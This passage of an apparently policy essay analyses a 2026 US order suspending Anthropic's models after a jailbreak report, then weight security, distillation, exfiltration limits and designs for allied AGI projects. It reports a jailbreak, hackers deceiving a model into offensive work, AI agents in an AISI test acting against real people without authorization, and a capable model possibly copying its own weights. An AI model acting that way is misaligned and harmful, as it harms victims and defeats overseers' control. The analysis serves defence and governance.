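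Favoring a short list of allies makes more sense for weights than for chips. Businesses in dozens of countries want chips, but a developer can keep the weights of its best model in a few well-guarded places and let customers elsewhere query the model. A future rule could therefore keep the control on weights and drop the national quotas on chips. Countries outside the list would probably complain less about such a rule.

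### The order to Anthropic

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It was a version of Mythos 5, a model with exceptional hacking ability, and had extra safeguards to block dangerous requests. The American government and Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test those safeguards before launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

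A researcher at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then reported a way around the safeguards (a jailbreak). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the report to American officials, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world. The requirement covered foreigners in the United States who were not permanent residents, including Anthropic's employees. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

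Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it needs a license, effective immediately. BIS can send one without consulting the public first. The bureau had often sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but had never used one to cut off an AI model already in use.

Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models kept working. Businesses that had built the new models into their operations had to stop mid-task, and businesses that used the models through other companies' cloud services lost access too.

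The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. A senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* blamed the company's "recklessness".

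Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration the company reviewed, the model found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. The company added that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so the same standard would stop almost all new releases. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a fair and transparent process set out in law.

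The public evidence somewhat favors Anthropic, though much of it comes from Anthropic. The government's letter contained no technical details. Fable 5 returned with a new filter that, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, so the weakness was real and the company could fix it. The new filter blocks harmless requests from ordinary programmers more often than before. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, a worldwide shutdown was a very large response to a narrow fault.

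The legal basis was also doubtful. Commerce cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule meant to keep American products from foreign military intelligence services. That rule concerns certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but Lutnick applied it to foreigners from every country, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented. On June 23, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

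Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, and Commerce relaxed the order in two steps. In a June 26 letter, Commerce let a small group of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 without a license. These were American organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5 (Fortune, 2026).

On June 30, Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In return, Anthropic committed to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

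The government also influenced the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 without issuing an export order. At the government's request, OpenAI first offered the model only to a small group of partners and disclosed who they were. OpenAI called this a short-term step that should not become the "long-term default," according to Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. Trump's June 2 order had made government review of new models voluntary, but OpenAI had a strong reason to agree because Anthropic had been forced to shut off its best models two weeks before OpenAI announced the limited release on June 26.

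### What the order meant for allies

Britain had helped test Fable 5, but British users lost access to it along with everyone else, including Canadians. By contrast, Schneider (2026) noted in *Emergency Pod*, an AI policy podcast, loopholes in American rules still let China get some of the chips used to make such models.

Allies also had to wait longer for Mythos 5. The first trusted partners were American, and after the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for international members of Glasswing, its program for cyber defenders. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* quotes the company on this. A long delay could have left allied hospitals and power companies with weaker tools for finding security flaws in their own systems while attackers kept working.

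France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. Some European lawmakers called the order a "kill switch" and said the European Union needed its own AI. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, rejects that description, arguing that the order did not deliberately target Europe or any other ally. He is probably right about the motive, since Americans lost the models too. But a government planning its cyber defenses has to prepare for losing access whatever the reason.

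Few allies could replace American models with their own. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power behind leading AI. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and uses roughly 130 to 180 megawatts, while Isambard-AI, a leading British supercomputer, uses about five megawatts.

The United States can also set political conditions for countries that depend on its chips. The United Arab Emirates accepted American export rules and limits on its cooperation with China in exchange for chips and a huge data center project. The United States could use the same method to make members of an allied AGI agreement protect the model weights and uphold the ban on superintelligence. But if it also used this method to win unrelated trade disputes, members would have more reason to look for another supplier.

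Some customers in Europe and Asia were already doing so after the June order, according to CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations. Chinese open-weight models appeal to them because nobody can remotely switch off a copy they hold. But China could restrict its future models too, so customers relying on new Chinese releases would depend on China instead.

### Nationality as a filter

The order showed that a government can cut off access to a model within hours if the model runs on its company's servers. But it came three days after Fable 5's public release, which could be too late for a system able to do serious harm in a few hours. Before an AGI is released, officials would need to decide who may use it.

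Nationality is a poor basis for that decision. An online service may know a customer's payment card and approximate location, but neither proves citizenship. A Canadian may live in Texas, and a Chinese citizen may work for a bank in London. Many people also use AI through another company's product, so the developer never deals with them directly.

Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy so that it may collect data on users' citizenship and nationality, according to HSF Kramer. Even a citizenship check that was 99 percent accurate would misclassify two million people on a service with 200 million users. Checking citizenship would also require companies to collect sensitive documents that hackers could steal.

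Hostile governments are the users most likely to get around such a check. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its coding tool against about 30 organizations. They falsely told the model it was doing defensive security tests, and it carried out an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. The hackers used ordinary commercial accounts. A nationality rule might have made those accounts less convenient to get, but a spy agency can use false papers or pay someone with the right passport.

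In its trusted-partner letter of June 26, Commerce named the organizations that could use Mythos 5 and let their foreign employees use it too. The letter also exempted Anthropic's foreign staff. Filtering by employer is better than filtering by citizenship because an organization can vet its employees, record what they do with the model, and lose its place on the list if it is careless.

The same method could work for AGI if only a few thousand organizations needed direct access. Allied governments could each nominate laboratories, hospitals, infrastructure operators and security agencies, and a joint office could check them against common standards. Everyone else would still have weaker models. Smaller companies would have trouble getting approved, and officials could favor firms with political connections. Published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce both problems.

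### A firmer legal basis

Secret letters would be a weak basis for an allied AGI agreement. A president can send one without asking Congress or consulting allies, and can withdraw it just as easily. The June letters did not give companies a general standard for when a model becomes too dangerous to share. The government had also helped test Fable 5 before its release, but this did not prevent the dispute.

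Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a control for models with certain technical features, using a temporary category for technologies that are not yet on its main list. All developers would then know which models the control covered. That would be a clear improvement for weights. But Congress should directly settle whether BIS can control online access, because a court could decide that BIS has no authority over it.

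*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) calls for a standard process for judging a model's risks and for remedies in proportion to the problem. For a jailbreak like Amazon's, officials might first require a new filter or closer monitoring of suspicious accounts. They could suspend access for unvetted users if that failed, and order a full shutdown only for a fault that put many people in danger.

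Since the June order, Congress and the administration have been considering export controls, licensing and other limits on foreign access to advanced American models, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. In November, Commerce restricted Chinese companies' remote access to chips and servers, which limits what they can rent to build or run their own AI. A model-access rule would determine whether they could use an American AGI.

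Allies would also have to adopt similar laws, or a company could send restricted weights from whichever country had the weakest rules. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their controls on exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee called COCOM. In the early 1980s, the Japanese company Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg secretly broke its rules by selling the Soviet Union equipment that could make quieter submarine propellers. COCOM's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, would be poorly suited to managing AGI because it works by consensus and Russia is a member. The allies would need a smaller body with its own inspectors.

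Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that US export controls cannot stop the spread of leading AI. The history of encryption supports their view. In the 1990s, the US government restricted exports of strong encryption as a munition, but the knowledge spread through academic papers and free software, and officials had largely given up the controls by 2000.

At first, AGI would be easier to contain than encryption. A few programmers could write an encryption program on an ordinary computer, but anyone without an AGI's weights would need a large data center to train their own. Containment would get harder as training got cheaper. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that a control that eventually fails can still keep a country from the best models for months or years. This delay would hurt an ally that lost access by mistake, but it is much of what an export control can achieve against a hostile government.

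### Guaranteed access

An ally that gave up building its own AGI would want assurance that it could keep using somebody else's. Woodward and Rogoyski propose that governments negotiate access as they negotiate secure supplies of energy or weapons. Allies would get promises of published criteria for any restriction, consultation beforehand, exceptions for allied users, and remedies if they lost access anyway.

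The criteria would have to cover specific faults. In June, nobody outside the government knew how dangerous a jailbreak had to be to justify a shutdown. Anthropic has since been working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a system for scoring jailbreaks, according to Quartz (2026). The score would depend on how much ability a jailbreak unlocks, how many kinds of task it affects, and how easy it is to discover and use as a weapon. Allied governments could agree in advance on the score that would trigger each restriction.

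Consultation is harder to promise because a real emergency might leave only minutes. A workable rule would let the United States impose a restriction first if it explained itself to allies within a day, and the restriction would end after a week or two unless they agreed to extend it. However, an American president might not let allies end a restriction on a model that he believed foreign spies were using.

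Exceptions for allied users would probably help most. Woodward and Rogoyski want national cyber agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and teams that respond to cyberattacks to keep their access even when a government restricts everyone else. Commerce made a similar exception for a few American organizations, but only after two weeks. If allies had agreed on the list beforehand, those users could have kept their access from the first evening. Such an exception would be safe only if the fault lay in the safeguards for the general public. A model that was escaping human control would be dangerous in anyone's hands, so every user should lose access to it.

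Remedies could include compensation or a right to buy another supplier's services. Compensation would not replace a cyber defense tool during an attack, but a government that expected to pay it would have more reason to choose a narrower restriction. The paper also suggests that countries use their own strengths in negotiation. For example, the Netherlands could ask for guaranteed access in return for continuing to supply ASML's machines, but Kenya has no comparable leverage and would do better negotiating as part of a group.

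Even a written guarantee might not satisfy allies. The United States deliberately made civilian GPS signals less accurate until 2000 and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. European countries built their own satellite system, Galileo, despite decades as US allies. Woodward and Rogoyski think promises about AI are harder to trust, because private companies own the models and have obligations to shareholders and creditors as well as to their government.

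If allies responded to AI cutoffs as Europe did to GPS, several might try to build AGI themselves. Most could not afford it alone, but a group of rich countries might, and each new project would add another set of weights to protect and another government to keep within the ban. Giving allies reliable access therefore supports nonproliferation, even though it limits the American government's freedom to cut off a model.

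Woodward and Rogoyski advise countries not to rely on promises alone. Important users should have at least two independent suppliers, plus a fallback model whose weights they store at home. They should also own enough chips to run it and practice switching to it. Such a system would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, far less than competing to build the best models.

Storing the AGI on an ally's soil would give that ally the strongest guarantee of access, because Washington could not immediately switch it off by sending a letter. But it would also give thieves another place to steal the weights. A safer compromise is to keep the AGI at a few protected sites and let each ally hold a weaker model for emergencies. If an ally lost access to the AGI, its hospitals and power companies could keep working with the less capable model.

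## How AGI leaks, and the security an ally would need

Keeping AGI at a few protected sites, with allies as guaranteed users, works only while nobody else has a similar system. Outsiders could steal the weights, train their own model on the AGI's answers (distillation), download a comparable model that another developer has published, or build one themselves. Good security can prevent theft and make distillation harder, but it has no effect on published models and little on independent development. Because Chinese developers are months behind American ones, the restriction could fail even if nobody ever stole the weights from an ally.

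### Stolen weights

Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while running a finished model of that generation cost less than half a cent per 750 words, according to RAND (2024). A thief who has the weights pays only to run the model.

RAND knew of one leak of a leading model, arguably two. In 2023, somebody posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA online about a week after the company began sharing them with researchers. In January 2024, a model from the French company Mistral leaked through an employee of one of its customers. Neither leak required hacking the company, because both companies had given the weights to outsiders they trusted.

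These leaks are a poor guide to what spies can do. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and sending soldiers to seize the building, and attackers have used most of them against other targets. Restrictions can still do more against theft than against any other kind of leak, because the owner controls the building, the staff and the machines.

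### Distillation

Customers can copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights by training another model on its answers, a method called distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might have in a few weeks, so a limit on each account would probably not have stopped them. Several Chinese laboratories deny relying on distillation.

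A distilled copy may be much weaker than the original. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Moonshot's latest model is so much worse at hacking than American ones. This is unproven but plausible, because a model can learn common answers from examples more easily than it can learn to solve rare, difficult problems.

RAND recommends looking for suspicious patterns across all users, since an attacker can split its questions among many accounts. An AGI project could go further and serve only a few thousand vetted organizations, without showing them the model's reasoning. A vetted organization could still train a smaller model on the answers, so its contract should forbid that.

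### Published weights and Kimi K3

Nobody can take back a model's weights once they are published, so, as RAND points out, securing particular copies no longer has any value. Guarding an AGI would also lose most of its value if another company published the weights of a comparable one.

Open models trail closed ones in general abilities by about four months on average, according to Epoch AI. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports a gap of four to seven months in hacking, down from six to ten for most of 2025. On short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June, matched the best closed models from February. In longer attacks on simulated networks, it only matched a model from the previous November, but AISI considers that comparison weaker evidence because it used fewer tests. Barry's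 later estimate of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 suggests that the gap may have stopped shrinking.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, and the British and American government testers, UK AISI and CAISI, published their assessment a week later. Moonshot has since published the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The testers found that Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code in 41 tasks that involved attacking the software behind the Chrome browser. The best closed models did so in 20 tasks on average.

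The testers also had the models attack a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, and it completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models finished it in six and seven.

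The network had deliberate weaknesses and no defenders, so a real one could be much harder to attack. The testers had also switched off the American models' safeguards, which most customers cannot do. But average scores overstate how much protection the gap provides, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 10 percent chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once. AISI also estimates that a long attack run costs only about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for the closed models it matched.

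Allied governments could ban their companies from publishing an AGI's weights, but Chinese companies make most of the strongest open models. Stopping those releases would take an agreement with Beijing or chip controls strict enough to keep Chinese companies from building such models. AISI warns that its figures don't predict whether open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026, so the alliance should not count on a longer gap between closed and open models.

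### Independent development

A country can still catch up without stealing or copying anything. The cost of training the most advanced models grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, but the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls. If the first AGI cost $10 billion to train and the cost of matching it fell by two-thirds each year, a follower could train an equally capable system two years later for about $1.1 billion.

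Secrecy about training methods would slow followers, but methods are harder to protect than weights. RAND points out that an engineer can leave with a model's basic design in his head. In January 2026, an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI supercomputers to benefit China.

A stolen idea is less useful without chips, because the thief would still need large training runs to confirm that it works at scale. Chip controls and training limits are therefore the main protection against independent development.

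### RAND's five security levels

RAND defines its levels by the attackers that a system could probably stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login and ordinary commercial security software |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; security tests by outsiders |
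| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorists, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them; two people to approve sensitive code |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware; no personal devices near the weights |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priority | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence |

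RAND requires two independent layers of security for SL3, four for SL4 and eight for SL5, because it assumes that a strong attacker will already know how to defeat some of them.

RAND's security levels date from 2024, and attackers have better tools now. Woodward and Rogoyski mention Anthropic's report that a preview of its most advanced model had found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. Criminals with a model like that could attempt attacks that once required a state agency. Auditors should therefore test a site against current AI tools, not just check for the measures on RAND's list.

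### How secure the companies are

AI companies do not publicly state which of RAND's security levels (SLs) they have reached, and no government rating of them on that scale appears to be public. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most leading laboratories were just finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4.

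The estimate comes from one person, but it fits what Anthropic has published. In May 2025, the company announced more than 100 security controls in *Activating ASL3 Protections*, including a rule that two people must authorize access to the weights. The controls were mainly meant to stop sophisticated non-state attackers. Anthropic's policy, quoted in the critical forum post *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, did not promise protection against employees working for a foreign government. Those aims correspond roughly to SL3.

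Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2026. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reports that the policy now requires protection against insiders and mentions SL4, and that it recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders as senior as a company's own chief executive. But GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic has made some safeguards, including a RAND security level, conditional on other companies matching them, because it might otherwise fall behind. An allied agreement could remove that worry by requiring every project to meet the same level at the same time.

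### What the top level would cost

In 2024, RAND considered SL5 not yet possible and expected that reaching it would take help from national security agencies. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with security engineers from the leading laboratories, is trying to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft of the requirements, assumes an attacker with up to $1 billion, several years and the equivalent of 1,000 experts.

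Much of the work has to start years in advance. The buildings need electronic shielding and controlled entrances, like facilities that handle secret intelligence. Chipmakers need years to add the necessary security features, and Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on another processor for some of their protection. The task force wants a laboratory that has made these preparations to be able to switch to SL5 within six months.

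That schedule leaves little time to spare, because Thiergart and colleagues want SL5 ready for laboratories that are close to fully automating AI research, and they note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. A laboratory that waited for AGI before it started building SL5 security would have to stop work for years or continue without adequate protection.

Daily work would also slow down. The network would be disconnected from the internet, and the weights would sit in a single building, inside a "weight enclave" that could run only tested and approved code. A company that now trains a model across several sites might have to carry updates between them on encrypted disks, perhaps once a day. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that training this way may prove infeasible.

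Experts disagree about whether these security measures are worthwhile. Some told RAND that SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The evidence for either view is mostly secret, so a government should ask its own intelligence agencies to try to break in before it pays for the most disruptive measures.

For allies, the largest drawback would be losing ordinary online access. The draft allows remote offices on the isolated network if they have the same physical security and encrypted connections, so an ally could use the AGI from guarded rooms in its capital while the weights stayed abroad. But its hospitals and laboratories would have to send their questions through those rooms, which would be much less convenient than using a website.

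### Limiting outgoing data

A thief who controls a data center's computers still has to get a very large file out. Copying out two terabytes of weights would take about 33 minutes at one gigabyte per second, but more than six years at ten kilobytes per second. Anthropic began using limits on outbound data rates in 2025. The SL5 draft would build such limits into hardware, so a hacker could not remove them by taking over the software.

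But thieves may not need the whole file. RAND warns that a compressed version can still perform well, and that for some models, even a quarter of the file might provide dangerous abilities.

| What the thief copies | Size | Time at 1 gigabyte per second | Time at 10 kilobytes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| The complete model | 2 terabytes | 33 minutes | 6.3 years |
| A version compressed to a quarter of the size | 500 gigabytes | 8 minutes | 1.6 years |
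| A quarter of the compressed version | 125 gigabytes | 2 minutes | 145 days |
| A much smaller model | 20 gigabytes | 20 seconds | 23 days |

RAND therefore advises setting the limit as if the model were at least ten times smaller. For a two-terabyte model, this would reduce the six years to less than eight months.

Small limits for individual researchers can add up to a large total. RAND suggests a total of less than 1 percent of the weights per year, or 20 gigabytes for a two-terabyte model. It also suggests a gigabyte per month for each researcher, with perhaps 50 accounts, which would allow 600 gigabytes a year. An attacker who controlled all 50 accounts could take 200 gigabytes, a tenth of the model, in four months. The project would therefore also need a firm limit on the total.

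Some of RAND's experts called output limits incredibly useful, while others thought they would not work and would badly disrupt legitimate use. How useful they are depends partly on how many people the model serves. If a million users each received ten kilobytes of text a day, about 1,700 words, the data center would have to send out 116 kilobytes per second. At that rate, the full two terabytes could leave in 200 days. A tight limit is therefore practical for a guarded research project but not for a popular public service.

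Even a very tight limit would not stop several kinds of theft:

- Someone could carry out a disk, or soldiers could seize the building.
- An employee who was authorized to copy the weights to a new site could make an extra copy.
- A thief could take the weights from another site with weaker security.
- A spy could steal training methods, which might fit in a few pages.
- A customer could distill the model from answers that the limit allowed out.

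The limit also depends on dangerous models staying large. If researchers learned to fit the same ability into a 20-gigabyte file, the project would have to rely on its other defenses.

### Entry conditions for an ally

An ally that only uses the AGI should face lighter conditions than one that stores the weights, because every additional copy adds risk. If each site had a 5 percent chance per year of leaking its weights, the chance of at least one leak over three years would be 14 percent with one site and 54 percent with five independent sites. Most allies should therefore get secured rooms for using the model, and the alliance should approve a new storage site only for a strong reason, such as keeping a backup.

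Before any weights arrived, auditors from other members would try to steal a dummy file of the same size. They would repeat the test without warning, using insiders as well as hackers, and could suspend a site that failed. The site should not choose its own auditors. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. An alliance would need a more independent arrangement, since a national project might prefer a lenient auditor from its own government.

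Staff vetting would have to cover spies as well as careless employees. The SL5 draft has five levels of trust. It calls for interviews of applicants and their references at the top two levels, and for restrictions on some people after they leave. Even the most trusted staff would enter the most sensitive areas in pairs. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet people well enough without government help. Allied governments already run security clearance systems, but they would have to agree on common standards and share warnings about people who move between projects.

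Few people need direct access to a model's weights. At security level SL3, RAND would let 50 people work directly with the weights on an isolated network and only 20 make copies. Some of its experts wanted the total kept to the low tens. An ally that insisted on access for hundreds of its own engineers would be a poor choice of host.

The ally would have to promise not to pass the weights on, even to its own army or a trusted company, because approved recipients can be the source of a leak, as they were with LLaMA and Mistral. Sharing a smaller model distilled from the AGI should count as a transfer too. Otherwise, the ally could keep the original weights to itself and still give away much of the AGI's ability.

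Logs should record every use of the weights and every attempt to copy them, and should be stored where the host's administrators cannot alter them. Automatic alarms should monitor the logs, and people should also review samples. The host would have to accept inspection as part of the deal, although the logs could hide the content of ordinary work.

Suspected thefts would also need a fast reporting channel. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests adapting CRITIC, an American system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time it took to get a warning to the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. If someone were copying model weights, a nine-hour delay could mean that the warning arrived too late to stop them.

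Remote shut-off would protect the alliance from a host government that changed sides or tried to keep the AGI for itself. The host's machines could run the encrypted model only with a key that expired every few days unless the alliance renewed it. Chips could also erase their contents if someone opened them, which would matter most for an ally with a hostile army on its border. But a shut-off would not disable a copy that a thief had already decrypted, and it would revive allies' fears of losing access in a dispute.

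Finally, the host must be able to contain a model that may not obey. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a sufficiently capable system could copy its own weights to outside computers before its training was finished. According to the SL5 draft, such a model is a kind of insider threat, and many defenses against spies should also work against it. The draft does not yet include measures specific to this danger.

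Experience with current models shows that expertise alone is not enough to contain them. AISI has disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine cyber tests took sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the Hugging Face break-in on OpenAI's decision to reduce the models' safeguards in a poorly isolated environment, and they reject the idea that the models had gone rogue. If they are right, an ally could practice containment on weaker models before it has an AGI. The alliance should require a good record with those models before it sends anything stronger, and it should require the host to stop the AGI whenever the host can no longer show that containment is working.

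### What a few months are worth

If other developers are only four to eight months behind, even perfect security might keep AGI within the alliance for less than a year. That delay could still be valuable. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare by using the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools. If organizations repaired half of their remaining flaws every two months, a quarter would be left after four months and 9 percent after seven.

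Time might also become more valuable as AI improved. If AGI made safety research ten times faster, its holders could do more than three years of today's work in four months. They could use that time to test their containment, warn other governments and develop defenses to share later.

The argument against sacrificing much for such a delay is that many defenses take longer than that to build. Woodward and Rogoyski say that AI may already be finding software flaws faster than organizations can fix them. If repairs took a year to reach half of the vulnerable systems, almost 80 percent of those systems would still be vulnerable after four months. Defending against an engineered disease could take even longer, because countries would need new vaccines, factories and clinics. Excluded states would also have a grievance against the alliance and another reason to build their own AGI.

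The delay probably justifies guarding the weights, because anyone who stole them would have the AGI immediately. It is a much weaker reason to exclude a country such as China, since the ban on superintelligence needs its cooperation. Strict security could also shrink the allies' lead. If it slowed the allied project by 20 percent while a rival four months behind kept its old pace, the rival would catch up in 20 months.

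A ban on superintelligence would shorten American developers' lead. They now stay ahead partly by continuing to improve their models, but under the ban they would have to stop at AGI. A rival eight months behind could then catch up in about eight months, or somewhat longer if it had depended on distillation. To keep AGI within an alliance for years, governments would also have to stop everyone else from training or publishing models at that level, which would probably require China's agreement.

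## Who would belong to an allied AGI project and who would control it

Governments that kept AGI at a few guarded sites would still have to decide who owned it, who could give it orders and who could switch it off. The published designs range from an American project that consults its allies to a single laboratory for the whole world. They differ most on China, which could join as an equal, buy a minority share or stay outside. In one design, the members eventually build superintelligence, so governments would have to change that design before using it under a ban.

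### Four designs

The simplest design leaves the United States in charge. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership between the US government, its democratic allies and companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and OpenAI. Belfield compares it to the F-35 fighter jet program, in which allies share the cost and get access according to what they contribute. That program ran late and over budget. He considers several voting systems but expects the US government to reject them all, because each could cause deadlock or let the United States be outvoted. The US government would instead consult its allies and then make the decision itself, and an ally that disagreed could leave.

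Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, proposes a project modeled on Intelsat, which governments set up in 1964 to own a worldwide system of communications satellites. Each member's voting power depended on the size of its share. Forethought's follow-up, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), includes a draft treaty with nine founders. Five of them, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, make products essential to the chip industry. The members would pay one or more AI companies to develop AGI for them.

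Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a single laboratory, open to any country, with a monopoly on training models above a compute limit. They suggest 10²⁴ FLOP, the same limit as in the MIRI draft. The laboratory would start with models no more capable than existing ones and build more capable ones only after proving that the first models are safe. *Taking control* (2023) adds that the laboratory would give the world democratic oversight of AGI. That would be hard to achieve if China, a one-party state, were one of the main sponsors.

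A fourth possibility is to pool chips as well as research. Members would move most of their advanced chips to a few remote sites under an international authority, which would develop AGI there and give each country a share of the computing time. The authority would start with strong executive powers, like the body that oversaw Western Europe's coal and steel industries in the 1950s.

| | US-led partnership | Intelsat for AGI | MAGIC | Pooled chips |
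|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | The US, democratic allies and companies | Nine founders; other countries and large companies can buy in | Any country that enforces the monopoly | Any country that gives up most of its advanced chips |
| Ownership | Governments and companies together | US 52 percent, other founders 15, countries in good standing 10, later buyers 23 | The members together | The authority controls the chips |
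| Votes | The US decides | By shares, with a higher bar for major decisions | Left open | An executive decides, but members can dismiss it or force a pause |
| Custody of weights | An American site, perhaps with licensed copies abroad | Encrypted, with every founder holding a part | One neutral site, or fewer than ten laboratories | A few monitored sites |
| Who can switch it off | The US | The founders' leaders | Left open | About 30 percent of members |
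| Benefits | Access for all partners, with the US first | Profits according to shares | Fair division among members | Computing time, partly by population |
| China | Outside, with arms-control agreements later | Can buy shares but isn't a founder | Possible co-sponsor | Full member |

### What a vote would be worth

Forethought would give the United States a majority of the votes because it doubts that the US would accept less. The US could therefore decide ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would require two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders, which in practice means the US and at least five allies.

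The draft treaty leaves out the founders' consent rule, the part that protects the allies. Companies could buy shares but not vote. If they bought the whole 23 percent on sale, the US would hold 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5 percent, enough to pass any major decision alone. The treaty should restore the consent rule or cap the largest member's vote.

The United States began with about 61 percent of the vote in Intelsat, but the permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 limited any member to 40 percent. Forethought also plans a permanent arrangement, due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. But AGI might give Washington more power than satellites ever did, and a government that had controlled AGI for five years would have little reason to give up its majority in negotiations.

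Forethought's list of major decisions also omits starting a training run, although members would need a two-thirds vote to adopt the safety policy that governs training. A system could escape during training, so a project operating under a ban on superintelligence should give allies a direct vote on every large run.

### One site or several

A single site is easier to guard than several but also easier to seize. Belfield would put the project's computers in the United States, protected by American security agencies. He cites an experiment in which training a small model across several locations was 1.7 to 2.3 times slower than training it at one. But if the United States fell out with its partners, they would have paid for a system they could not access, and their freedom to leave would be worth much less than before construction started.

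Hausenloy and colleagues prefer to put the laboratory in a neutral country and suggest Singapore, which has good relations with both Washington and Beijing. Singapore has the expertise to host the laboratory but could not defend it against either superpower. Forethought would put half the chips in the United States and half in other founding countries, so no single government could seize them all.

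Belfield would also consider sending the weights to licensed companies or agencies in each allied country. He compares this to a central plant that supplies enriched uranium to power stations under inspection. But unlike uranium, weights are not used up, so an ally could keep running its copy indefinitely after leaving the project.

### Whether one member could run the model alone

Under Belfield's plan the United States could. Forethought tries to prevent this by encrypting the weights so that six of the nine founders must agree to unlock them. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a suitable method in 1979:

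1. A computer encrypts the weights with a key, which is a very large number.
2. It draws a random curve that crosses the vertical axis at that number. For a group of six, the curve is a polynomial of degree five.
3. Each founder receives one point on the curve.
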